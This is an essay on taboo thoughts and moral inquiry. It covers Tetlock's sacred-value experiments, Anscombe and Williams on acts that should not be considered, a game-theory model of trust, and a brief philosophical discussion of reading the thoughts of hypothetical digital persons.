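# Taboo Thoughts in Moral Inquiry, and What Thought Monitoring Would Do to Them

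## What it means to entertain a taboo thought

A taboo thought is one that people in a community feel nobody should have, whether or not the thinker acts on it. Putting a price on a child's life is a familiar example. Philosophers, novelists and reformers regularly have to imagine acts and opinions that they or their neighbours find repugnant, and many people feel that merely imagining such things makes a person morally tainted. Psychologists have studied this reaction in experiments. Philosophers disagree about whether a thought alone can be wrong. A newer question concerns minds that might one day run on computers, whose thoughts an outsider could perhaps read directly.

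In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked people to judge Robert, a director at a major hospital. Robert can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old who needs one, or on better equipment and salaries that attract talented doctors. The comparison offends because a child's life is a sacred value for most people. Tetlock and colleagues use that term for any value that a moral community treats as infinitely or transcendently important, so that its members refuse to trade it against ordinary goods. Weighing a sacred value against money is a taboo trade-off. If Robert had one liver and two dying boys, he would face a tragic trade-off between two sacred values, which is terrible to think about but isn't considered indecent.

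### Seven attitudes to one idea

Suppose Robert thinks of the hospital keeping the million dollars and Johnny dying. That is the content of his thought. We can't tell from the content alone how he regards it, because he could take at least seven different attitudes toward it.

Robert might suppose it for the sake of argument. In an ethics seminar, he grants that the boy dies and works out what would follow, including which other patients the money would help and what he would owe the parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) describes supposing as forming a hypothetical representation, usually to reason through its consequences. He might instead imagine it in a story, reading or writing about a director who lets a child die, with the phone call to the family and the quiet ward afterwards. Philosophers dispute whether supposing is just a thin kind of imagining.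 Richard Moran proposes that imagining tends to stir up feelings and supposing does not, which would explain why the story may upset Robert when the seminar does not.

The idea might also come to Robert involuntarily. He is signing an invoice when it occurs to him that Johnny's death would balance the budget, and he is appalled. Kendall Walton, whose work on make-believe shaped this field, distinguishes spontaneous imaginings from deliberate ones. Robert's is spontaneous, so anyone who blames him for it is blaming him for something he did not choose to do.

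Fantasy is a more awkward case, in which Robert returns to the idea because he likes it, perhaps for the new equipment or the relief of never again meeting a difficult family. *Entertaining as a Propositional Attitude* (Kriegel 2013) distinguishes considering an idea to find out whether it is true from contemplating it with no such purpose. Kriegel's examples of contemplation are innocent, such as picturing world peace because it is soothing or imagining a short conversation with a dead grandfather, but an enjoyable fantasy of Johnny's death has the same structure. This doesn't necessarily mean that Robert wants the boy dead, since people can imagine what they do not wish for. Philosophers disagree about what kind of desire, if any, is involved when an imagined event pleases someone. Gregory Currie and others posit a make-believe counterpart of desire, which would let Robert "want" the death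 only inside the fantasy. Amy Kind objects that people engaged with fiction simply take themselves to have real desires about what happens in it. Even on Kind's account, a desire about how a story goes need not be a desire about the actual Johnny.

Weighing the idea as a live option is another attitude. Robert now has the file on his desk, must answer by Friday, and has not ruled out refusing, though he may still decide to pay for the operation. The experiment concerns this attitude. Tetlock and colleagues varied whether Robert decided quickly or only after long thought.

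The last two attitudes, belief and intention, involve taking a stand. Robert may believe that letting Johnny die is right, even if he lacks the nerve or the authority to do it. The content of his thought has shifted slightly, from an event to a moral verdict on it, which will matter below. Kriegel suggests that judging something true is entertaining and affirming it, while believing it is a standing readiness to judge it true, which persists even in dreamless sleep. Finally, Robert may intend to let Johnny die, which roughly means deciding or planning to do so. He could believe this is right without intending to do it, or intend to do it while believing it is wrong.

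To entertain a thought is to hold it in mind and follow it through, without thereby believing it, wanting it or intending it. Supposing and imagining are clear examples. Robert entertains an intrusive thought only if he takes it up. Fantasy adds pleasure to entertaining, and weighing adds a willingness to act if the reasons support it. On Kriegel's account, entertaining is neutral, in that a person who merely entertains an idea has taken no position on whether it is true or would be good.

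Not everyone grants that this neutral state exists. Eric Mandelbaum has argued that people instantly believe any proposition they entertain, and that doubt comes only afterwards, if at all. If that is right, Robert in his seminar believes for a moment that Johnny is dead, or, if the topic is ethics, that the death is justified. Kriegel replies that anyone can look inward and find an idea on which they never took a side, but introspection seems weak evidence about a process that is supposed to be over in an instant. His better reply is that if entertaining an idea merely causes a belief, the two are still distinct, and one can ask about the ethics of each. The dispute also has a practical side, because Tetlock and colleagues draw on a related claim by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people's first reaction to a proposition is to accept it, to explain why even a thought that someone rejects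 at once might leave a feeling of contamination.

### Why the phrase "thinking about wrongdoing" misleads

"Robert thought about letting the boy die" is true in all seven cases. English has no simple way to mark the differences between them, and people have faced capital trials because of those differences.

Under a statute of 1351, it was treason in England to "compass or imagine" the death of the king. Lawyers usually took the words to mean designing or intending it, but within fifty years, according to The National Archives' *Compassing and imagining treasonous words*, the courts had interpreted "imagine" extremely broadly. The word's meaning was disputed again in 1794, when William Pitt's government charged a group of radicals with high treason. Their stated aim was to reform Parliament, and they had never said that they meant to kill or depose George III. The London Review of Books'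 *Imagining the King's Death*, a review of John Barrell's history of the trials, describes how the word's meaning shifted between planning the king's death, fantasising about it and merely thinking about it. Prosecutors asked jurors to picture a chain of events in which the radicals' activities put the king's life in danger. Thomas Erskine, for the defence, objected that only intentions mattered under the law. The jury acquitted the shoemaker Thomas Hardy, who was tried first.

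William Godwin, the radical philosopher, had already joked that the judge and the ministers were the only ones imagining the king's death, and his point was fair. A prosecutor who describes the king's death to a jury has the forbidden content in mind, and so do the jurors who follow him, so a ban on the content alone would make them all guilty.

People arguing about taboo thoughts often misunderstand each other because they use "think of" for different attitudes. One person says that a decent doctor would never think of letting a child die for money, meaning that a decent doctor would never treat it as an option. Another answers that medical ethics would then be impossible to teach, meaning that students have to suppose all sorts of things. These two may not disagree at all. For a real disagreement, they must be talking about the same attitude. The interesting disagreements tend to concern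 fantasy and live options, where the thinker is neither plainly neutral nor plainly committed.

### Two tasks of moral exploration

Moral exploration means examining acts, arguments and moral outlooks, including ones that now seem repugnant, to find out what is right. It involves two tasks that are easy to confuse. The first is to imagine a wrong act. The second is to imagine that an act now thought wrong is permissible, or that one now thought permissible is wrong.

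In a very short story by the philosopher Brian Weatherson, Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane of a highway and holding up traffic. Craig, stuck behind them, takes a gun from his glovebox and shoots them both, and the cars begin to move again over the bodies. The narrator concludes that Craig did the right thing, because the couple should have argued somewhere out of the way. Readers have no trouble imagining the killing, but they balk at this last claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* describes them as hearing it as merely the narrator's opinion. Philosophers call this reluctance or inability imaginative resistance, and trace the observation to David Hume, who wrote in 1757 that readers easily enter into the factual errors of another age but need "a very violent effort" to share its moral sentiments.

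Liao and Gendler's *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance* sorts explanations of why readers balk at some moral claims in fiction into three groups. Some philosophers think readers cannot imagine what they are asked to imagine. Weatherson thinks this is because moral facts depend on lower-level facts, so once an author has settled who shot whom and why, the author cannot also decide whether it was right. Others think readers could imagine it but will not. Tamar Szabó Gendler, for example, thinks readers sense an invitation to apply the story's way of seeing to the actual world, and decline it. A third group, including Cain Todd, holds that the puzzle comes from the sparse stories philosophers make up, and that it usually fades once a reader has enough context. If the first group is right, some moral outlooks may be impossible to imagine, whereas if Todd is right, a good enough novelist could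 make most of them imaginable.

Robert's case shows how easy it is to imagine an act and believe one has imagined a different moral outlook. Picturing Robert as he turns down the transplant is easy. Imagining that he was right is harder, and many people will add facts to help, such as that the new equipment goes on to save forty other children. This makes the refusal much easier to accept, but only because the situation has changed. Robert is now weighing lives against lives, which is a tragic trade-off, and the reader's moral outlook is the same as before. The harder exercise is to keep the original facts, better equipment and higher salaries against one boy, and ask what it would be like to see nothing wrong in the choice. The same distinction applies to imagining that an accepted practice is wrong. A contented meat-eater who pictures a slaughterhouse has imagined an act, but he imagines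 another outlook only when he imagines that the Sunday roast is a grave wrong, with no new facts about the animal.

Gendler observes that people who resist imagining a repugnant moral claim can still suppose it. A philosopher can therefore take "Robert did right" as a premise and see what else it would commit her to, without ever feeling inclined to believe it. Whether supposing a claim is enough to learn anything about morality probably depends on the claim.

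### Digital persons and thought monitoring

A digital person is a mind that runs on a computer and matters morally for its own sake. It could be an emulated human brain or an AI. Holden Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ*, on Cold Takes, focuses on the human case and uses the term for extremely detailed computer simulations of specific people. The EA Forum's *Digital person* notes that Karnofsky also counts digital "descendants" of humanity. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that some digital minds might have claims to moral or political status on grounds other than sentience, and that human norms may not fit them without changes. No digital person is known to exist, so claims about how one would think under observation are inferred from human beings and, more weakly, from language models, the text-producing systems behind today's chatbots.

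Thought monitoring means reading a mind's internal states, sorting them by content, and recording the result or acting on it. Nothing like this happens to people in ordinary life. In 1477 an English chief justice remarked that no court could try a man's thoughts, since not even the devil knows them. In practice this has changed less than one might expect, and others still judge a person's thoughts from speech, writing and behaviour. If Robert says nothing and pays for the transplant, nobody will learn what he thought beforehand.

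Behaviour can reveal a lot about what a person thinks. In the Nautilus interview *Who Controls Your Thoughts?*, the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argues that software that infers people's thoughts from the websites they visit and the music they like is a nearer threat to human privacy than a device that reads brains. Such software still relies on something a person did, so it would miss the intrusive idea that Robert dismissed over the linen invoice. A monitor with access to a digital person's internal states might detect such an idea. Human law offers little guidance on this difference. A 2021 United Nations report, which McCarthy-Jones discusses, includes privacy of thought and immunity from punishment for thought among the elements of freedom of thought, but he considers the right so poorly defined that it remains unclear what counts as a thought.

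A monitor would also face the problem with the word "imagine". If it detected the idea that Johnny dies and the hospital keeps the money, it would know what the person was thinking about. To tell a seminar exercise from a plan, it would also have to read the person's attitude toward that idea. For a digital person, the line between imagining an act and doing it might shift, because a mind could simulate a victim in enough detail that the victim suffers. Some writers call this kind of wrongdoing, committed inside a computation, mindcrime.

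There are three competing views on what anyone, human or digital, may think. Some philosophers hold that a good person should not even consider certain acts. Others hold that no thought is morally forbidden. On an intermediate view, whether a thought is permissible depends on why and how someone thinks it. People who hold these views disagree about whether moral progress has depended on people thinking repugnant thoughts, whether dwelling on wrongdoing changes the thinker, and what happens to moral exploration when somebody is watching and can punish.

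## Tetlock's experiments on contemplating forbidden comparisons

Tetlock and colleagues proposed that people sometimes behave like amateur theologians, who guard certain values against contamination. On this view, a flat refusal to consider a trade can be admirable. Psychologists who study judgement often picture people instead as amateur scientists, who want to know what causes what, or as amateur economists, who want the best deal available. On either of those pictures, refusing to think about an option is a mistake, since thinking takes little effort and the option may turn out to be good. Tetlock and colleagues named their theory the sacred-value-protection model and tested it in five experiments.

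Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs* (1997), noted that people find it offensive, and not just confusing, to put a monetary value on their children, their friendships or their loyalty to their country. The difficulty of comparing unlike things can't be the whole explanation, because shoppers compare apples with oranges without feeling ashamed. Tetlock and colleagues' theory, which they sum up as "To compare is to destroy," starts from the claim that some relationships consist partly in refusing to make certain comparisons. A father who works out what he would accept for his daughter has already failed her in some way, even if the sum is enormous and he would never sell.

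Communities differ in which comparisons they find offensive. Alan Fiske distinguishes four ways people deal with one another. Families share things, armies and courts rely on authority, voters and friends keep things equal, and buyers and sellers use prices. Fiske and Tetlock hold that a trade-off becomes taboo when someone brings prices into a relationship based on one of the other three. Paying a dinner host in cash is rude, for example, but inviting the host back is fine. These boundaries also change over time. Americans could once pay a substitute to do their military service, but this became unacceptable between the Civil War and the First World War.

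Tetlock and colleagues predicted that people who learn that someone else has entertained a forbidden thought will respond with moral outrage, which includes judging the thinker's character harshly, feeling anger or disgust, and wanting to punish him and anyone who lets him off. They predicted that people who have entertained the thought themselves will engage in moral cleansing, meaning acts or stated intentions that reaffirm the threatened value. Older theories of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own convictions, generally required an act, but the new theory included a "mere contemplation effect", in which a forbidden thought makes a person feel tainted even if he rejects it almost immediately. The researchers also predicted that he will feel more tainted the longer he contemplates the thought, and that onlookers will be angrier the longer they believe he did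 so.

### Robert thinks it over

In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of the story about Robert, the hospital director. In half of the versions, Robert faced the taboo trade-off between Johnny and the money, and in the other half he faced the tragic one between two boys. The versions also differed in whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and made it after much thought, and in whether he saved Johnny.

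Participants rated Robert's decision and their feelings about it on 7-point scales, and the researchers combined most of these ratings into an outrage score. Participants also said whether they would fire Robert, punish him or end a friendship with him. A last question asked whether they would volunteer some of their time for a city campaign to increase organ donation, and this served as the measure of moral cleansing. These were the averages:

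| What Robert did | Outrage (1–7) | Willingness to volunteer (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Money or Johnny (taboo)** | | |
| Chose the money after long thought | 5.71 | 5.36 |
| Chose the money quickly | 5.14 | 4.78 |
| Saved Johnny after long thought | 3.43 | about 5.3 |
| Saved Johnny quickly | 1.51 | 4.17 |
| **Johnny or another boy (tragic)** | | |
| Saved the other boy after long thought | 3.33 | 3.97 |
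| Saved the other boy quickly | 4.31 | 4.45 |
| Saved Johnny after long thought | 3.05 | 3.77 |
| Saved Johnny quickly | 4.43 | 4.10 |

Robert attracted the least outrage when he saved Johnny without hesitating. When he saved Johnny after long thought, outrage more than doubled. Long thought made less difference when Robert chose the money, perhaps because people were already so angry about the choice. When he had to choose which of two boys would get the only liver, outrage was lower if he deliberated (an average of 3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that readers took the long deliberation as a sign that he respected the gravity of the choice.

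Observers penalise a man for deliberating over a taboo trade-off, perhaps because they read hesitation as a sign of bad character. But the penalty is milder than it first appears. The Robert who agonises about the money and then saves Johnny scores below the middle of the outrage scale, about level with the Robert who agonises over which of two boys to save. He also draws less outrage than the Robert who chooses between the boys quickly. The unusual figure in the table is the 1.51 for the Robert who rejects the money at once, so the result could equally be described as a reward for refusing to deliberate.

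It is also unclear whether people objected to the time Robert took. His quick decisions were always easy and his slow ones always hard, so observers may have objected to his being torn. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, argue that sacred values can make decisions easier, since people who treat a value as absolute often refuse to trade it off at all. In two experiments, they found that the difficulty of a decision and the negative emotion around it followed different patterns. If they are right, finding the choice hard suggests that Robert does not treat the value as absolute, however long he takes to decide.

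The volunteering figures follow a similar pattern with smaller differences. Willingness to help the organ-donation campaign averaged 4.88 after the taboo story and 4.06 after the tragic one. Among readers of the taboo story, it averaged 5.33 when Robert thought for a long time and 4.46 when he decided quickly. Among readers of the tragic story, it was slightly lower when he thought for a long time (3.87) than when he decided quickly (4.27). Everyone read one of the stories before answering, so we can't tell whether the taboo story raised people's willingness above its usual level or the tragic story lowered it.

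Readers of the case in which Robert hesitates and then saves Johnny were only mildly outraged, yet they were about as willing to volunteer as readers of the other versions. Tetlock and colleagues admit they thought of their explanation afterwards. They suggest that readers could hardly condemn a man who had done the right thing, but had a queasy feeling that it had been a close call and that he might choose the money next time.

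### Activists, insurers and believers

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected 90 with consistent outlooks: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and a lawyer's services, and nine trades that offend most Americans, including the sale of votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the ordinary purchases, though the libertarians felt little outrage at the taboo trades.

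To measure cleansing, the researchers invented a ballot proposition that would legalise buying and selling adoption rights, and asked the students how willing they were to help defeat it. Half answered before they saw the list of trades and half afterwards. Liberals who answered afterwards averaged 5.68, against 4.35 for those who answered beforehand, and conservatives averaged 5.46 against 4.48. The order made little difference among libertarians (2.08 against 2.12), who thought baby auctions a good idea, or among Marxists (5.31 against 5.47), who already found much ordinary commerce distasteful. But there were so few libertarians and Marxists that the researchers would probably have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

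The rise among liberals and conservatives is good evidence that something about going through the list affected them, since everyone answered the same question and only the order changed. But besides contemplating the items, these students had just stated which ones they found immoral and which the law should ban, and one of the items was the sale of adoption rights. Someone who has just condemned baby-selling may agree to campaign against it simply to be consistent.

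Two of the experiments were about statistics that people think it is wrong to use. In Experiment 3, 199 students judged an insurance executive who was deciding whether to cover houses in towns with many fires and break-ins. When the researchers mentioned that the risky towns were 85% Black, liberal students objected much more strongly to charging those towns higher premiums. They held that the company should not use the figures even if the figures were true, and they were no more inclined than other students to dispute them.

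In Experiment 4, 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. They saw the premium that would earn the company a fair profit in each neighbourhood, from $100 where fires were rare to $1,000 where they were common, and they knew that a flat rate of $430 would work too. Each quoted a price to a homeowner in the most dangerous zone. Some then learned that 70% of the people in that zone were Black, against 10% in the safest. Of 52 liberals, 27 lowered their price on hearing this, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut their price by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22.

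Liberals who had learned about the racial pattern also showed more interest in a rally for racial equality and in events such as an African American art show. They scored 13.8 on two 9-point questions combined, against 10.6 for liberals who had not learned about it. This was the largest cleansing effect that Tetlock and colleagues reported a size for, but the participants had acted rather than merely contemplated something. They had quoted a price, if only in a pretend exercise, and many of the liberals now thought it was unfair. They were not considering anything forbidden when they quoted it, because nobody had yet mentioned race. Guilt about an unwitting act explains the result at least as well as contamination by an idea does.

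Experiment 5 comes closer to the theory. The researchers asked students to consider alternative versions of the life of Jesus. In one, Joseph does not believe that Mary conceived through the Holy Ghost, so Jesus grows up without a father and develops a very different personality. A control group considered similar reasoning about ordinary people, such as whether a child whose father leaves early will turn out differently. The researchers used a questionnaire to sort all 225 students by how fundamentalist their Christian beliefs were.

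Fundamentalists reacted to the claims about ordinary people much as everyone else did. But they resisted the claims about Jesus, scoring 7.4 on a 9-point scale, compared with 5.4 for students with moderate fundamentalism scores. Fundamentalists' outrage averaged 5.40 for the biblical claims and 3.31 for the secular ones. They were also the most likely to say they would give more support to religious causes in the coming year.

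These students had entertained the forbidden thought themselves, because their instructions were to assume each starting point for the sake of argument and say what would follow. About half of them answered the questions about religious causes before they rated a hypothetical author who endorsed the claims. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other half, so the answers evidently did not depend on condemning anyone first. This experiment is the best support among the five for the mere contemplation effect.

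### Whether anyone felt tainted

Later writers tend to describe these results as findings about how people feel. McGraw, Davis and colleagues, in *The price of not putting a price on love*, cite the 2000 experiments for the claim that taboo trade-offs "trigger identity threats and distress". In a review chapter, Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues list moral cleansing among people's "behavioral" responses. But the researchers measured cleansing only by asking people on questionnaires what they would do for a campaign, a rally or a church, and they inferred the taint from those stated intentions. The ballot proposition in the first experiment did not exist, so nobody could have campaigned against it.

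Participants did report some feelings, but mostly about other people's proposals and decisions. Experiment 5 came closest to measuring taint directly. Students said whether they felt queasy, disgusted or morally violated, and fundamentalists scored highest. But a believer can feel violated by a suggestion about Jesus without feeling tainted, that is, without feeling that he did wrong by considering it. Tetlock and colleagues also observed that many participants seemed to dismiss the offensive ideas quickly and regard the matter as closed, which people who feel contaminated don't usually do.

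The prediction about time has even less support. Only Experiment 2 varied how long anyone deliberated, and that person was Robert, whom the participants read about. The researchers did not control how long participants themselves thought about the price of a child's life. These experiments therefore provide evidence that observers react to another person's long deliberation, but not that people feel worse the longer they think.

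Tetlock and colleagues offer a rival reading of their first two experiments, in which people were responding to a perceived threat or need. A list that includes baby auctions might suggest that support for them is growing. The story about Johnny might make the shortage of organs seem more urgent. Someone who volunteers for either reason is responding sensibly to what he has read and needn't feel dirty.

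Need alone does not explain the figures very well. The story of the two boys also mentions the shortage of donors, and a second liver would have saved the child Robert has to turn away, but its readers were less willing to volunteer. A threat to readers' values fits the figures better, because a director who seriously considers keeping the money shows them that a hospital might do such a thing, whereas having to choose between two patients for one liver threatens nobody's values. Experiment 2 can't separate this explanation from contamination. Tetlock and colleagues believe that both processes were at work and that further experiments could separate them. One could, for instance, ask people to put a price on a child's life in private, where nobody proposes to act on it, and see whether they still volunteer more.

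The cleansing effects were also modest. The researchers calculated that their manipulations explained 8% of the variation in willingness to volunteer in Experiment 1, excluding libertarians and Marxists, and 7% in Experiment 2. The figure for Experiment 4 was 21%, but participants there had acted on the forbidden statistic.

The evidence for outrage is much stronger than the evidence for volunteering. In Experiment 2, thinking for a long time counted against Robert in the taboo story and in his favour in the tragic one. The F value for this pattern, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, was about 54 for outrage and 5 for volunteering. If someone repeated the experiment, the pattern in outrage would be more likely to appear again.

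Expressing outrage also did not make people less inclined to cleanse. Under what Tetlock and colleagues called the compensatory hypothesis, both responses help distance a person from a forbidden thought, so someone who has done one should have less need of the other. In Experiment 5, students who had already condemned the author were about as keen to support religious causes as students who had not. Experiment 4 tested the related idea that people who could correct their price immediately would have less need to cleanse, but they were just as interested in the rally.

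The researchers had also allowed for the opposite result, which they called overkill, where people use every defence available. They suggest that people did this because ticking a box takes no effort. That may well be true, but a theory that allows either result gains little support when one of them occurs.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that a smaller result from Experiment 4 fits a competing theory better than their own. Liberals who had used the race-linked statistics were slightly more willing than other groups to help find a missing student (6.6 on a 9-point scale, against 6.2 for the next highest group). The psychologist Claude Steele's theory is that people who feel bad about themselves can recover by affirming almost anything good about themselves. Tetlock and colleagues had expected people to reaffirm the particular value under attack.

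### Attempts to repeat the findings

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of these experiments, meaning a repeat with the same materials and measures. This is a serious gap because many findings fail to replicate. Replication Index, a website about the credibility of research, cites work by Tyner and colleagues (2026) in which only about half of the originally significant claims held up.

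In one relevant follow-up, *Thou shalt not sell nature*, Stikvoort, Lindahl and Daw (2016) had people in a laboratory consider either a taboo trade-off between nature and money or a trade-off that was not taboo. They then measured how much people said they would donate to an environmental cause and how much they actually donated. The taboo trade-off affected the actual donations but not the hypothetical ones.

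This is encouraging, since a real donation is better evidence than a stated intention. But Stikvoort and colleagues found no effect on hypothetical donations, the measure most like the one in the 2000 experiments. It is also still an inference that participants felt tainted, because the trade-off might have increased donations simply by reminding people that nature is under threat.

A better-known claim, about physical cleansing, has done badly in replications. In 2006 Chen-Bo Zhong and Katie Liljenquist reported that people who copied out a story about an unethical deed, in which a lawyer shreds a document that a colleague needs, then found cleaning products more desirable than people who copied out an ethical version. Psychologists call this the Macbeth effect. Earp, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *Out, Damned Spot*, repeated the study in Britain, the United States and India with much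 larger samples (153 participants in Britain alone, compared with 27 in the original). They found no overall effect in any of the three countries. British students rated the cleaning products at 3.08 after the unethical story and 3.09 after the ethical one.

These failures don't count directly against the sacred-value experiments, which had nothing to do with washing. Zhong and Liljenquist's participants read about someone sabotaging a colleague, which is ordinary wrongdoing rather than a taboo comparison, and then rated toothpaste and disinfectant. But a warning from Earp and colleagues does apply to the nature experiment, which is a looser follow-up that tests the same idea by a different method. They caution against relying on such follow-ups because journals tend to publish the successful ones, while a failure may not even make anyone doubt the original.

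### How firm the boundary is

People may call a value priceless and still sell it, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, tested this with real money. They had 43 adults choose between paired statements about themselves. The pairs ranged from preferring Coke or Pepsi to being willing or unwilling to kill an innocent person. Participants could refuse to sell an answer or name a price between $1 and $100 for switching to the opposite statement and signing a document containing it. On average they put 58.6% of their answers up for sale. They were least willing to sell answers about the sanctity of human life, especially the lives of children.

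In a follow-up survey 6 to 14 months later, participants cited right and wrong to explain 73.2% of the choices they had refused to sell, compared with 27.8% of those they had been willing to sell. Some may have refused only because $100 was too little. Still, they passed up a chance of real money, which participants in the 2000 experiments did not have to do, and their explanations suggest that many were following a rule rather than calculating.

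Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who respond to a taboo trade-off with outrage often go along with it once someone reframes it as a routine or tragic one. Robert might win over some of his critics by saying that the million dollars will save other patients. Opposition to organ sales softens when people come to believe that such sales would save lives without exploiting the poor. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, later studied such reframing in religious and pharmaceutical marketing.

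Tetlock connects this flexibility to scarcity. Communities say life and justice have no price, but hospitals and courts have budgets, so somebody has to set a price, at least implicitly. A new description of the trade may be more honest than the old one, since money a hospital saves on one patient often does go to treat others. It may also hide a bad trade from people who would reject it if they saw it clearly. To find out which, someone has to examine what the hospital would do with the money, which means making the comparison the taboo forbids.

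## The view that some acts should not even be considered

Some philosophers would answer that Robert should never make that comparison. They think letting Johnny die is not among a decent hospital director's options, so he doesn't work out what the hospital would gain from the boy's death and then turn the gain down. Arguments for this view come from moral philosophy, game theory and experiments on how options come to mind, and a reader could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

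### Anscombe and the corrupt mind

In 1956 the University of Oxford proposed an honorary degree for Harry Truman, the former American president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher at the university, tried and failed to stop it. As the Integrity Project (2015) recounts, she was horrified that Oxford would honour a man she considered a mass murderer. She also recognised that most of the country thought the bombings terrible but reasonable, and that this attitude fitted the moral philosophy then current at Oxford.

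Elizabeth Anscombe's essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958) objected that all English moral philosophers since Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, left room for killing an innocent person if the consequences of refusing were bad enough. She called this outlook consequentialism, a name still in use. Her test case was arranging for a court to execute a man for something he plainly did not do. If someone really thinks, in advance, that it is open to question whether such an action should be "quite excluded from consideration", she wrote, "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind."

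Anscombe wants to exclude the act from consideration. Forma de Vida's *Two Cases of Moral Corruption* quotes her sentence as if she wanted to bar anyone who asks about the act from philosophical discussion. The mistake is understandable, because she does refuse to argue with such a person, but her refusal is not a rule about who may take part.

The words "in advance" matter too, because Anscombe added in a footnote that someone who has this thought in the concrete situation is merely a normally tempted human being. She is harder on the philosopher who calmly treats the execution as an open question than on the frightened official who considers it for a night. The people who judged Robert in the hospital experiment were less forgiving than Anscombe, and held his hesitation against him even though he faced a real decision.

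The same footnote discusses a case that somebody raised when Anscombe read the paper aloud, in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a war with hydrogen bombs. She objected that such examples allow only two courses, when nobody can know beforehand what a real situation will offer. The government might pretend to comply and arrange the man's escape. Her reply suggests that ruling an act out has a practical advantage. An official who will not execute the man has to keep looking for another way, when he might otherwise stop too soon.

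Anscombe held that punishing a man for what he clearly has not done is unjust, whatever the expected consequences. She did not appeal to disgust, as the bioethicist Leon Kass later did when he argued that repugnance can contain wisdom. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), replied that her "corrupt mind" remark begs the question, and as an argument it does. Someone who wonders whether saving enough lives could justify the execution may already agree that it is unjust, but want to know why that settles the matter. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, argues that she misunderstood the history of utilitarianism, and reads her as basing morality on divine commands. If that reading is right, readers who do not share her faith need another reason to refuse even to consider the execution.

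### Williams on the unthinkable

Bernard Williams offered a reason that does not depend on religion. In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), he and J. J. C. Smart argued opposite sides in separate essays. Smart defended act-utilitarianism, the view that an action's rightness depends only on how good or bad its consequences are. He accused some of his opponents of "rule worship" because they would keep a generally useful rule even when breaking it would do more good.

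In his own essay, Williams described a man who finds certain acts unthinkable. Often they would not enter his head, and he would find it dishonourable or morally absurd even to count them as alternatives. He may also refuse to say what he would do in certain monstrous situations. He can imagine them arising, but he doesn't believe that moral reasoning could produce an answer in them, and he thinks it insane, or at best frivolous, to spend time working one out. A consequentialist can always find an answer, because some outcome will be at least slightly less bad than the rest. Williams remarked that consequentialists would have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

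In Williams's best-known example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, all twenty will die. Williams was inclined to agree with utilitarians that Jim should shoot. But he objected that utilitarianism makes this answer obvious, because it doesn't distinguish between killing a man and failing to stop somebody else from killing him. Williams argued that a person who thought this way would have to abandon his deepest commitments whenever doing so led to a better overall outcome, and so would lose his integrity.

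Both philosophers thought about atrocities a good deal. Anscombe wrote about burned cities and judicial murder, and Williams asked his readers to picture Jim with the gun in his hand. So a sensible version of their view, like a sensible law of treason, must allow people to think about such acts. It can forbid only treating the act as a live option, as Robert did with the file on his desk. A historian can spend years working out how a court came to execute an innocent man, what the judge stood to gain and how he justified it afterwards, without ever asking whether to do the same.

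On this reading, the view permits a great deal of moral exploration, including nearly all imagining of wrong acts. It is less clear whether it permits the other task, imagining that a forbidden act is permissible. Anscombe condemns someone who *really* thinks the question open, so a student who only supposes it is open during a seminar presumably escapes her criticism. But if the student may not let the seminar change her mind, she has to assume that the argument for the execution is wrong and can only look for the mistake. Williams's man is stricter, since he won't discuss certain hypothetical cases at all. Williams himself made one hypothetical case famous, that of Jim, but perhaps Jim's predicament isn't monstrous enough to count. If so, it is hard to say where the monstrous cases begin. Williams was also describing an outlook that a person might have, without requiring everyone to share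 it.

Somebody also has to decide which acts belong on the list. In "Modern Moral Philosophy", Anscombe gives examples of what the Hebrew-Christian ethic forbids whatever the consequences, including killing the innocent, betraying a friend, idolatry and sodomy. Many readers who share her horror at judicial murder now think sodomy does not belong on the list. They could reach that conclusion only by being willing to question whether it did.

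### Trusting people who do not look

A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) use this example in *Cooperate without looking* to introduce the envelope game, a game-theory model that might explain why people distrust those who calculate.

Two players deal with each other repeatedly. At the start of each round, Player 1 receives a sealed envelope containing the size of her temptation to betray Player 2, which is low with probability *p* (more than half) and otherwise high. She can open the envelope or leave it sealed, and then cooperates or defects (betrays Player 2). Player 2 sees whether she looked and what she did, and decides whether to end the relationship. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

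When Player 1 cooperates, she gets *a* and Player 2 gets *b*. When she defects, she gets *c*ₗ if the temptation is low and *c*ₕ if it is high, both more than *a*. Player 2 then gets *d*, which is negative. Hoffman and colleagues assume that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is below zero, which means defection does so much harm that Player 2 would rather have no dealings with someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

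Suppose Player 1 is a night guard and Player 2 owns the museum where she works. An honest night is worth 1 to each of them. Every night, thieves leave her an envelope containing a bribe, worth 2 on nine nights out of ten and 50 on the other. If she lets them in, the owner loses 20. The job has a 90% chance of continuing after each night, so it lasts ten nights on average, and a guard who is always honest can expect to earn 10 in total.

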